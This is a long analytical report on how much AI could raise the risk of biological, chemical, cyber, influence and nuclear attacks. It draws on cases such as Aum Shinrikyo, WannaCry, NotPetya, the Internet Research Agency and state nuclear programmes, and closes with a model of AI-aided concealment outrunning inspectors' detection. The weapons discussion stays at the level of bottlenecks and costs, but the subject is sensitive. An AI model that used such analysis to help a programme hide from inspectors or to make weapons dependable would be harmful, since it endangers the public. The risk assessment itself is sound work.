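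Specialists disagree about whether advice can replace practice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no training in chemistry who carried out complex syntheses to make an explosive. The case suggests that a determined amateur can get far with written instructions, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and can die or become contaminated without anyone noticing. Their other example, past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses, is more relevant, though instructions that are enough for a virologist may not be enough for a novice.

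Even a very good adviser would have had several problems to fix. Bleek describes the cult's failure as overdetermined, because even if it had obtained a dangerous microbe, it would probably have failed to grow it, infected its own members, or failed to spread it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cult had a one in five chance of succeeding at each of four steps: obtaining the microbe, growing it, avoiding infection, and spreading it. Its overall chance would have been 0.16%. An adviser that guaranteed success at two of the steps would have raised that 25-fold, to 4%, and the cult would still probably have failed. An adviser that raised the odds to four in five at every step would have raised the overall chance to 41%. The danger therefore depends less on how good the advice is at any one step than on whether it helps with every step, including the physical ones.

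### Why the nerve gas did more harm

Danzig thought that people with the right training could make a chemical weapon by following existing instructions, and the cult could buy the equipment on the open market. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), the authorities had not noticed the cult's purchases before the Matsumoto attack, and investigators then took six days to identify the poison.

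The cult also told few people about its plans. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while others staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. This somewhat weakens the argument that AI would make plots safer for the plotters by replacing accomplices, since a leader with obedient followers can get much of the same protection by dividing up the work. Shortly before the subway attack, the cult planned to release botulinum toxin in a station from sprayers hidden in briefcases, but the member responsible held back and left the toxin out. The toxin probably would not have worked anyway. An AI agent would not have removed the risk of a member holding back, because somebody still had to fill the briefcases.

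By then the cult had built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident in the summer of 1994 had shut it down. When the cult learned that police were about to raid it, it hastily made a batch and attacked first. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argues that only the poor quality of the sarin and the crude way the cult released it prevented tens of thousands of casualties. *AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

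The first claim is more modest than it sounds, because casualties include the injured. The attack injured thousands of people, so tens of thousands of casualties would have been perhaps five or ten times the actual number. The second claim is much bolder. A thousandfold increase would have meant 13,000 deaths in Tokyo instead of 13, and the essay does not explain how advice would have achieved that in a few days without a working plant. Advice would probably have helped the most if it had come months earlier and prevented the accident.

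### Other groups with money and degrees

Like Aum, other well-funded groups got poor results. Peter Bergen reviews the record since 2001 in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax a population larger than New York City's, but its mustard gas was weaker than that used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers told Bergen that people died from the blasts, not the chlorine.

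These groups had educated members. Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and that most of those had studied science or a technical subject. Expertise did not guarantee a high death toll. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub. The comparison is not quite fair because Ivins may not have wanted to kill as many people as he could. The first letters included advice to take penicillin.

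Bergen draws on other researchers for a likely reason: terrorists prefer weapons that are easy to get and that work, such as rifles and trucks. AI would therefore have to make an exotic weapon dependable, not just possible, before it changed what most attackers do. Aum is the worrying exception because it wanted an apocalypse, which rifles could not bring about. Danzig found it striking that the cult kept returning to biological weapons after every failure. His study also found that the failures did the cult very little harm. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from the roof where the cult was spraying anthrax. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In the retry model, Aum is an attacker whose failed attempts almost never alert the defender.

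### The Morris worm, WannaCry and NotPetya

A computer worm spreads without human help once it is released. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one to gauge the size of the internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *37 years ago this week, the Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet* (2025). A programming error made it spread much more aggressively than he had intended. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, it kept reinfecting machines that already had it, and the copies accumulated until the machines stopped working. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018).

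One student's program spread so far because many of those computers had the same weaknesses. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* traces its spread to flaws in programs that came with one family of the Unix operating system. Once Morris had found those flaws, the worm could infect each new computer without further effort from him. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report from the auditors of the US Congress, found that university experts had removed the worm from most sites within two days and that it did no permanent damage. The clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents that eWeek cites.

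The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017, locking the files on each computer it infected and demanding at least $300 in bitcoin. The American and British governments attributed it to North Korea. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret until someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it. The attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which run its hospitals, and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

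Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted the first wave by luck. He found an unregistered web address in the code and registered it, hoping to track the infection. The worm had been checking whether that address existed, and once it did, new copies shut themselves down.

WannaCry's victims had paid the attackers only about $140,000 by August 2017, partly because word spread that paying did not bring the files back. One common estimate puts the losses at $4 billion, which means the attackers collected less than a hundredth of a cent for every dollar of damage. Profitability is a reasonable guide to which crimes people will keep committing, but a poor guide to how much harm a single automated attempt can do.

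NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files, so its purpose was evidently destruction. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and could also spread with passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole network of patched ones. Any company with an office in Ukraine was exposed. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that Maersk recovered a vital part of its network records only because a power cut had taken a machine in Ghana offline before the worm arrived. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

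| | Machines hit | Estimated losses | Apparent aim | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Up to 6,000 | From $100,000 into the millions | To measure the internet | Experts removed it, at most sites within two days |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more | Ransom money | A researcher set off its off switch by accident; patching |
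| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable total; 49,000 at Maersk alone | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate | To damage Ukraine | Companies disconnected their networks and rebuilt them |

The loss figures are rough because they mix repairs, lost sales and guesses about companies that never reported anything, but the difference between 1988 and 2017 is too large to be a counting error. WannaCry infected a far smaller share of the world's computers than the Morris worm did, certainly less than 0.1 per cent, but by 2017 hospitals and ports could not work without computers.

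Some security experts told eWeek that the internet had become too varied for another worm to infect a tenth of it, as the Morris worm had. Mark Rasch, who prosecuted Morris, thought it was as vulnerable as ever. No worm has reached that share again so far, but the two worms of 2017 did their damage while infecting a far smaller one. All three worms depended on large numbers of machines having the same security flaw. AI agents that vary their attempts would depend on this less, but would need far more computing power per victim.

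None of the three programs did quite what its makers seem to have wanted. Morris lost control of an experiment, the makers of WannaCry earned almost nothing, and NotPetya damaged companies in dozens of countries besides Ukraine. Automation multiplied the harm but gave the makers no way to control it. Fear of hitting its own side might keep a government from using such software, and better control would remove that restraint.

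### The Internet Research Agency

The effects of persuasion are harder to measure than damage to computers. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed hundreds of people to pose as ordinary internet users. According to the US indictment of February 2018, more than 80 of them were working on the operation aimed at Americans by July 2016. The wider project, which also targeted Russians and others, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million in September 2016.

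According to Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference, the Internet Research Agency's Facebook accounts made about 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook estimated that these may have reached 126 million people. On Twitter, the Agency controlled 3,814 accounts, which posted about 176,000 tweets in the ten weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Only about 8% of those tweets concerned the election.

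The figure of 126 million counts everyone who may have had at least one such post in their feed, whether or not they read it. Facebook told Congress that the Agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 of the items Americans saw in their feeds over the period. If an AI had written ten times as many posts, and Facebook had shown each just as widely, the share would have been one in 2,300. An operation like this was limited by people's attention, which does not increase when more posts are written.

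Later studies found little sign that the campaign changed minds. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users for about a month in late 2017. They found no evidence that contact with the Agency's accounts substantially affected any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people most likely to have such contact were already strongly partisan. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of almost 1,500 Americans with records of what they could have seen on Twitter in 2016. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Agency's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Agency's.

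Both studies covered only Twitter, and neither could rule out a small effect, which might matter in a close election. They also did not measure the effect of the Agency's private messages to American activists, who did not know whom they were dealing with. Its staff persuaded some of these activists to help organise rallies. According to Mueller's report, some rallies attracted few people or none, while others drew hundreds. Recruiting activists this way was slow and personal, closer to the romance-baiting frauds than to mass posting. If AI makes influence campaigns more effective, it may well be through conversations like these, with replies written for each person. The studies of the Agency's tweets provide almost no evidence of how well that would work.

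### A small and skewed sample

Failed attempts leave few traces. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's botulinum attacks in 1990, and if the cult had given up two years later, probably nobody outside it would know that it had tried. Even after the arrests, investigators cared more about the sarin, and nobody seems to have questioned the members closely about the biological programme until Danzig's team did. Japan executed Asahara and twelve other senior members in 2018, so there will be few further interviews. Other groups may also have failed unnoticed, in which case the known record makes such weapons look easier to build than they are.

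The known cases are also very few. Bleek, writing soon after the Danzig study appeared, counted only two non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass casualties, but two failures are little evidence about how other attempts would turn out. Even if half of all such attempts succeeded, the first two would still have a one in four chance of both failing. A columnist quoted in CNAS (2011) summed up the Danzig study's message as a game of Russian roulette in which many of the chambers turn out to be harmless and some are loaded.

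The bias is in the opposite direction for worms, because people forget the many that died out early. The three in the table show what a worm can do at its worst, but not how often one spreads that widely.

No attacker in any of these cases had a machine that could plan. The worms followed fixed rules, and WannaCry's code had no way to detect that somebody had registered a web address to study it and keep running. Aum's members could have changed course when the mice survived, but they were unwilling to accept the result. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often a persistent machine that could plan would have detected such a mistake and found a way round it.

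## What past nuclear weapons programmes needed

Aum Shinrikyo failed largely because it lacked skill and judgment. Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon also needs fissile material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which this was not true. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, it then turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, and an inventive student would eventually have worked it out. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and curious people would still have destroyed many cities.

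A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons are so hard to make. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no non-state actor ever has.

However, Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario removes two obstacles. Someone who could make a bomb from a battery and a pane of glass would need neither a factory nor engineers to design, build and run one. AI can do some of the engineers' work but cannot replace the factory, so it matters which of the two has held real programmes back.

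### Four stages

A nuclear weapons programme has four stages, though a government may work on several at once. The first is basic research. The second is producing fissile material, either by enriching uranium or by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the used fuel. The third, weaponisation, is turning that material into a working device. The fourth is delivery, which requires an aircraft, a missile or another way to get the device to its target.

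Producing fissile material is the hardest part of a weapons programme to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium and separating plutonium give off detectable emissions or need large installations, whereas weaponisation can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Governments and inspectors therefore focus on the material, both to restrain programmes and to detect them early. Countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards at their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors visit periodically, fit seals and cameras, and check the operating records. Some governments also share what they learn from satellites and intercepted signals.

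The work that AI agents do best, such as reading, calculating and writing software, falls mostly under research and the desk-based part of weaponisation. Inspectors could seldom detect that work even when people did it. In *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), the IAEA warned that its monitoring in Iraq could not guarantee to detect weapon studies done on a computer, even though it had been inspecting the country for seven years under unusually strong powers. Automating such studies would hide little that was not already hidden, but it might remove some of the clues people leave when they draw salaries, travel and talk.

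### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after it had been little more than theory. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret report on the project's personnel. The peak understates how many people the project took because turnover was high. At the Hanford construction site in Washington state, where the project made plutonium, a fifth of the workforce turned over in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the end of the war, or one American in every 250. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, and its related sites had at most a couple of thousand workers.

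Spending was just as lopsided. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives this breakdown up to the end of 1945, based on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Item | Cost in millions of dollars at the time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
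| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants (a back-up for making plutonium) | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Los Alamos accounted for 3.9% of the Manhattan Project's cost. If machines had done all the laboratory's work for free, the project would still have cost 96% as much. Even this overstates the saving, because about half of the laboratory's money went on buildings, equipment and other one-off costs, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). If machines had also done all the project's other research and development for free, the saving would have been just under 8%.

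A cheap step can hold up an expensive project, so speeding it up can save time even if it saves little money. But when a government designs the weapon and produces the material at the same time, finishing the design early leads to a bomb sooner only if the material is ready too.

Delivery added little to the cost of the American bomb project only because the United States was already mass-producing the aircraft. Modifying 46 bombers, training their crews and supporting them cost $76 million in 1996 prices, compared with about $20 billion for the bombs. Wellerstein puts the cost of building the whole bomber fleet at about $2.5 billion in the money of the time, more than the atomic project cost, and notes that delivery systems accounted for most Cold War spending on nuclear weapons.

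The 4% figure is also low because the Americans were first. They did not know which method would work, so they built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as the plutonium production facilities. A later programme could choose one method, which would lower the total cost and make design a larger share of it.

The Soviet programme is the closest historical test of how much it helps to be given expert knowledge. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on answers that other people had worked out, somewhat as a very good AI adviser might. According to a history that Bostrom cites, the Soviet Union would have had its bomb within another year or two without the spies. A year or two could matter a great deal in a crisis, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that the programme needed about 600,000 people. Wellerstein argues that Germany's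 scientists were wrong about several things but not hopelessly far behind, and that Germany failed to build a bomb because it never turned laboratory work into industrial production.

### When the factory workers count as labour too

The plants also employed many skilled people, although the sum so far includes only the designers as labour and puts the plants under material. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

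The accounts that Wellerstein uses divide the spending into 73% for plant and 27% for operations. They don't define these terms, but his best guess is that plant means construction and other one-off costs, and operations means things like wages and electricity. If machines had run every site for free and electricity had also been free, the project would have cost 27% less. This is much more than 4%, but most of the cost would remain, and by the bottleneck formula the saving is at most a factor of 1.4.

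Most of the 73% was for construction, which also takes labour. Machines that could weld, pour concrete and install pipes would reduce the human labour needed, and they could also build more machines. The remaining requirements would be raw materials, energy and the time it takes to build a very large plant. The 1945 accounts can't be used to estimate how small that remainder might be, because they do not separate construction wages from the cost of materials.

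How much money AI could save therefore depends on the kind of AI. Software that works at a desk could take over the design and some of the planning, and it might also save money elsewhere, for example by finding a mistake in a plant's plans before anyone built it. Machines able to build and run factories could reduce the largest part of the cost. They would not necessarily make a large enrichment plant harder to see, since it would be just as large with nobody working in it.

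### Designs without material

In the spring of 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. The laboratory wanted to know what another country, the "Nth country", could achieve on its own. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has compiled the fullest public record of this Nth Country Experiment. Robert Selden joined the two physicists in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The participants could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help with computing, but they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

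The laboratory had expected the job to take a year. It ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, with the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

It is less clear whether the design would have worked, because censors removed almost everything in the report that bears on this (Wellerstein, 2012, *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). The surviving fragments of a review by two Livermore scientists suggest that the young physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein guessed that it would have been a few kilotons at most. The only evidence of success he saw was Dobson's memory, decades later, of a senior colleague saying the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

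Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 slightly strengthen the physicists' case. That colleague, James Frank, also told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Both statements are summaries without the supporting calculations, and the laboratory stood to benefit somewhat from a striking result. Still, it now seems more likely than it did in 2012 that people who had seen the secret evaluation thought the design was sound.

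The three person-years matter more than the explosive yield for judging what AI could add. An AI that produced the same paper design for free would save a government three years of a physicist's salary, but it might do more for a group that could not recruit such people. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. He also thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding was much harder. Later scholars called much of that understanding tacit knowledge.

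The physicists also did not have to make anything. They assumed their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and a supply of plutonium. An appendix to their report described plutonium production as the major expense. It estimated about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. Iraq later spent far more than that, even allowing for inflation, which is a reason to be wary of paper estimates.

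In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, repeated the exercise with less training. He wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb, using public documents and some telephone calls to companies. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no secret information, awarded the paper an A and then took it out of circulation. According to Lange in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips had found nearly everything he needed except the plutonium. Newspapers made him famous as the "A-Bomb Kid", and someone from the Pakistani embassy asked for a copy of the paper, but he refused.

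Dyson later wrote that the design in Phillips's famous paper was too sketchy for anyone to ask sensibly whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information. An AI model can collect and explain public documents far faster than Phillips did, so it would have saved him much of his work, but he would still have lacked plutonium.

### Iraq's factories

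Iraq spent heavily on its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s but, according to the IAEA, produced no more than a few grams of fissile material. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme's equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Iraq had bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and European technology for centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It had also revived an electromagnetic method of enrichment that the Americans had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Davis and Kay judged that this method would have given Iraq enough material for a bomb in 18 to 30 months.

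IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year and had missed nearly all of this. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the inspectors went only to the areas Iraq had declared, which made up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about what went on in the rest.

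Outsiders' understanding of Iraq's nuclear programme changed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations ordered it to let inspectors in. Many of the clues they found were large physical objects. One site had a huge electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's story that it made transformers. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied photographs of the site's buildings. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. When their colleagues caught up with it, they found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq later admitted to almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Evidence about weaponisation, by contrast, came mostly from documents. In September 1991 inspectors seized papers from two offices in Baghdad, including payrolls and a progress report on weapon design. Iraqi officials held the inspectors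 in the car park for three days to try to get the papers back.

Inspectors can find evidence at a large plant, but only if they are allowed to look. In Iraq, they got that chance only after the country lost a war. Automation might reduce the evidence available to them. For example, a programme with fewer employees would leave fewer payroll records.

Although Iraq employed thousands of scientists, it also tried to save time by looking for material that already existed. In August 1995, Iraqi officials told an IAEA delegation about a crash programme they had begun soon after invading Kuwait in 1990. They had planned to divert highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors later accounted for all of the uranium, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war.

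Skilled staff and money were not enough to make the programme efficient. In *Unclear Physics*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq with Libya and finds that state capacity was crucial in both. According to CISAC's summary of her work, *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam Hussein split up government institutions to keep power for himself, which made his nuclear programme hard to oversee. She thinks Iraq could still have succeeded during the 1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. This is speculative, but it fits Davis and Kay's estimate.

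### South Africa's small programme

South Africa got further than Iraq with much less. At its peak, its programme could make only one or two weapons a year, and it took a tiny fraction of the defence budget, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The country began with two large advantages, according to the Nuclear Museum. It had one of the world's largest uranium reserves, and in 1957 the United States agreed to supply it with a research reactor. South Africa developed its own enrichment method and refused to put its pilot plant under IAEA safeguards.

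Accounts differ on when South Africa's nuclear weapons programme began. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that dates it to 1973, while F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended it in 1989, said the decision to start it came as early as 1974. South Africa built six weapons in total and then dismantled them.

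Other governments had reason to suspect that South Africa was developing nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure but went on to build the weapons. When de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had dismantled them, the news still came as a surprise (Pabian, 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). The IAEA then had to check whether South Africa had declared everything. According to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who all worked on IAEA safeguards, this took a great deal of effort and depended on South African help with access to disused plants and old operating records.

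South Africa is the best evidence that a country can build a bomb without a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its government had its own uranium, competent engineers and about fifteen years, and it built a small arsenal without anybody stopping it, though it still had to build an enrichment plant. Because the programme was small, skilled labour may have made up a larger share of its cost than in the American case. If so, cheap machine labour would have helped it more, but checking this would require a breakdown of its spending like the American one.

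### Libya and the Khan network

Libya tried to buy the nuclear equipment and weapon designs it could not produce itself. Its supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped lead Pakistan's enrichment programme and ran an international smuggling network. From the late 1990s the network sold Libya complete centrifuges, parts for many more, and documents on weapon design. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya announced in December that it was giving up the programme, and much of the equipment it handed over was still in its packing cases.

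Libya's equipment and documents were not enough to produce a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar at the VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament, that nearly every Libyan initiative stalled at once, mainly because the programme struggled to find people to do the work. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the state, including institutions that a nuclear programme would need. The Libyan authorities at one point believed they were only five years from a bomb, which she considered unrealistic.

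Labour was a bottleneck in Libya, the case in which AI might have made the most difference. Libya's few engineers could have used a model to understand the documents and find faults. The model might also have told Gaddafi that five years was unrealistic. But it could not have assembled thousands of delicate machines and kept them running, and it probably could not have replaced a working ministry.

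Libya's programme also shows that labour and material are less separate constraints than the Manhattan Project's accounts suggest. A government that buys centrifuges still needs skilled people to produce fissile material with them. Fissile material is scarce partly because these people are scarce, so automation that helped run the plants would ease the shortage of material as well as labour.

Each of these discoveries led governments to strengthen the system. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, traces the Additional Protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The Protocol gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog add that the exposure of Khan's network led analysts to use trade and shipping records more. They also observe that such improvements have come in bursts after a crisis,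 so inspectors have tended to be prepared for the previous programme.

### Why no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb

Most terrorist groups have never tried to get a nuclear weapon, and none could build an enrichment plant in secret. Even if Aum Shinrikyo had found uranium on its Australian land, it would still have had the hardest work to do, because natural uranium is not weapons material.

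A group that cannot make nuclear material would need material that someone else has made. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) think that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state actor, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. They therefore see access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck and protecting that material as the most urgent concern. Most of it is kept in buildings with armed guards and fortified barriers.

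The design requirements would also be lower for a terrorist. The Nth Country physicists aimed for an explosion large enough to matter militarily. Wellerstein recalls that Ted Taylor, an American weapon designer who warned of nuclear terrorism in the 1970s, argued that a far smaller one in the right place would be enough for a terrorist. Selden, the Nth Country physicist, went on to a career in weapons work. Asked after the September 2001 attacks whether terrorists could build a bomb, he said that it was "certainly possible" for a group with real technical skill and a lot of resources.

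Free design work from AI would save little for a government that has yet to build its plants, but it could save a good deal for anyone who already has weapons material. That could be a group that stole the material or a government that got it from abroad. Without Oak Ridge, Hanford, the special materials and the heavy-water plants, the Manhattan Project's cost drops from $1,890 million to $181 million, and Los Alamos's share rises from 4% to 41%. No terrorist group would copy Los Alamos, so the 41% is not an estimate of what such a group would spend. The IAEA warned in 1998 that if Iraq obtained weapons material directly from abroad, inspectors would have difficulty detecting it through monitoring inside the country, because Iraq would have skipped the stage they watch.

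No group has succeeded, but this is limited evidence because it could mean that security is good, that hardly anyone has tried, or that the few who tried lacked the skill. AI would matter little if the reason is good security, but much more if it is a lack of skill.

### About a dozen secretive cases

The nine nuclear states, South Africa, Iraq and Libya account for twelve nuclear weapons programmes, and a few other governments started one but stopped at an earlier stage. Twelve is too few for statistical analysis, and the programmes were not independent. The Soviet Union had spies in the American programme, and Libya bought from a man who had worked on Pakistan's.

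The list may also be incomplete. If South Africa had dismantled its weapons without disclosing them, historians might still disagree about whether it ever had any. A programme that failed early and left no buildings behind would be even easier to miss. The missing programmes are probably small, so the list could make nuclear weapons look more dependent on huge factories than they are.

The governments known to have run nuclear weapons programmes have disclosed only some of what they did. Only the American programme has a public account detailed enough to work out what share of resources went on design, and it is eighty years old. The IAEA complained in 1998 that missing documents left it unsure how much foreign help Iraq had received and how far some of the work had got. Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb therefore depend partly on what Iraqi officials chose to say.

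The effects of money and expertise are hard to separate, mainly because governments rich enough to build the factories usually had the engineers as well. Libya comes closest to an exception, but its state was also dysfunctional. No programme on the list had unlimited expert labour and nothing else, so we cannot learn directly from the historical record how far such a programme would get.

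## What models and nuclear experts expect AI to change

Researchers cannot learn from past programmes how far AI could advance an attempt to build a nuclear weapon, so they have built models, surveyed specialists and held workshops. They mostly agree that AI cannot replace fissile material. They disagree about how well it could help a government hide a weapons programme, and about which governments it would help.

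### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a race between two sets of tools. Some tools, such as 3D printing, computer simulation and AI models, could help a government build a bomb without anyone noticing. Others, such as satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records, help inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice. Allison and Herzog give concealment a score P and detection a score D, and follow both for ten years from 2025. The gap at time t is their Relative Advantage Index:

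RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A negative index means detection is ahead, while a positive one means a secret programme has a good chance of staying secret. Allison and Herzog set P(0) = 20 and D(0) = 50, so the index starts at −30. They chose these values, which are not measurements, to reflect the common view that detection has a comfortable lead today. The index can help show which of two policies works better under the same assumptions, but they warn that it is not a forecasting tool, so it can't show how likely a secret bomb is.

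The two scores grow differently because different people pay for the tools. Companies improve AI and manufacturing all the time to win customers, and a model that gets better at science for drug developers also gets better at the science behind weapons. Concealment therefore follows a smooth S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate, and the ceiling of 120 represents limits of material and physics that design software cannot remove. Detection tools have few buyers apart from governments, which tend to pay for them after a scare. A promising tool may then sit unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrets or reliability. Detection therefore improves in jumps. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. Allison and Herzog compare this with a "moonshot", in which governments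 quickly fund better sensors and analysis, and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

They run both cases at three speeds of AI progress. In "Limited AI", models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", concealment at first doubles about every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months.

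To turn the index into a risk, they also need to know how often governments try and how often they get caught. They assume one secret attempt every twenty years, by giving each of about ten technically advanced countries a 0.5% chance per year. As a check, they count the secret programmes discovered since 1991. Leaving out those that began earlier, this gives a similar rate, though it naturally misses any that nobody discovered. The chance of catching an attempt is:

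0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4·RAI))

The chance of detection is about 98% when detection leads concealment by 10 points, 55% when the two are level and 12% when concealment leads by 10 points. It never falls below 10%, because people running even a well-hidden programme may make mistakes. In the moonshot case, the chance falls more steeply as concealment gains on detection.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
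|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment overtakes detection: ordinary case | After 6.3 years | After 4.4 years | After 1.1 years |
| The same, with the moonshot | Not within ten years | After 7.2 years | After 1.4 years |
| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years: ordinary case | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| The same, with the moonshot | 0.3% | 12% | 32% |
| Chance if weak detection tempts more governments to try: ordinary case | 16% | 30% | 76% |
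| The same, with the moonshot | 0.3% | 12% | 59% |

The last two rows assume that governments would make up to four times as many attempts once concealment had a large and obvious lead.

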